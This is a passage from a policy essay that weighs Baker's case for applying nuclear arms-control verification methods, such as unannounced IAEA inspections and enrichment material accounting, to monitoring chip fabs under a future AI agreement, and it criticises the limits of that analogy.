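After two and a half years, they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascades. Inspectors may enter the sensitive area only occasionally, which limits what they can learn, but the operator doesn't know when they will come. Suppose, as an illustration, that a fab sent wafers to an undeclared line during three months of the year. Four visits at random times would have about a 68 percent chance of catching it in at least one of those months:

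1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

Most of the accounting at an enrichment plant can take place outside the cascades, because uranium arrives and leaves in cylinders that inspectors can weigh and sample:

uranium-235 in = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste

For example, 10,000 kg of natural uranium contains about 71 kg of uranium-235. If the plant turns it into 1,000 kg of reactor fuel that is 4 percent uranium-235, the fuel contains 40 kg of the isotope, and the remaining 9,000 kg of waste should contain about 31 kg. An inspector can check this without seeing the centrifuges or learning how they work.

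Wafers entering and leaving a fab balance in a similar way, but the number of good chips depends on the yield, which is secret. The enrichment model therefore suits counting wafers at the gate and occasional visits to the lithography area better than it suits a full account of chips.

Nuclear monitoring also has an advantage that fab monitoring lacks. Baker notes that making weapons-grade uranium in centrifuges scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at a distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. Inspectors can swab surfaces for signs of forbidden uranium, but they have no comparable trace to look for with forbidden chips.

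The politics were easier too. The six countries, Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany, were on friendly terms, and the inspectors came from international bodies. The compromise also protected secrets by limiting what people could see, without relying on an information barrier. It is strong evidence that a commercial plant can operate with inspectors near valuable technology, but offers little evidence on whether two rivals would trust an instrument inside one.

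### Baker's case for preparing now

Baker argues that preparation would reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements to ones that nuclear arms control has already managed. For each problem, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that faced a similar or greater difficulty but still won acceptance and worked.

Despite concerns about secrecy, almost every state disclosed the locations of its nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their weapon bases were. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct cost of inspections for a narrow AI agreement would be at most roughly what states already accept for nuclear inspections. The strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, despite legal and cultural resistance. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later spread to whole nuclear industries, and the superpowers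 accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

Researchers should develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. States should also set up a limited verification system with enough legal authority to expand quickly once there is political will. According to Baker's history, the IAEA could adopt some changes, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, while changes that needed ratification by national legislatures took years longer. A fab agreement could begin with gate counters at a few plants and similarly let the parties approve new instruments by vote.

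This argument supports fab monitoring only indirectly. Baker argues mainly about security features built into AI chips, and mentions chip-making machines in the discussion of secrecy only to say that they could raise similar concerns. Each problem was managed somewhere in the nuclear record, but that doesn't show that one agreement could manage them all at once. A fab monitor would have to be tolerated in commercial plants, as IAEA inspections are, and accepted by rivals, as New START was. It would also need an information barrier, which neither used routinely.

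The nuclear track record is also more limited than it looks. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system for each of three types of agreement, but those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Catching three attempts out of three would be only limited evidence that a system is reliable, because a system that catches half of all attempts would do the same one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). States have also tolerated considerable uncertainty. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its strongest agreements had undeclared nuclear activities.

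Verification would add manufacturing and computing costs to the cost of inspections. Baker says only that research and a narrow scope "could theoretically" keep the total within what states accepted for nuclear inspections. States are also likely to accept less expense for AI, because they currently give AI security a relatively low priority, though Baker thinks this may change as the risks become more pressing.

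Baker does not address whether states would want such a treaty, or most of the other reasons talks might fail. Governments negotiated nuclear verification after they had seen what the weapons could do, and they greatly strengthened IAEA inspections only after Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon. Baker describes some potential AI risks as more speculative. A fab owner that admitted a rival's inspectors today would accept a definite commercial risk to reduce a danger its government may not yet believe in.
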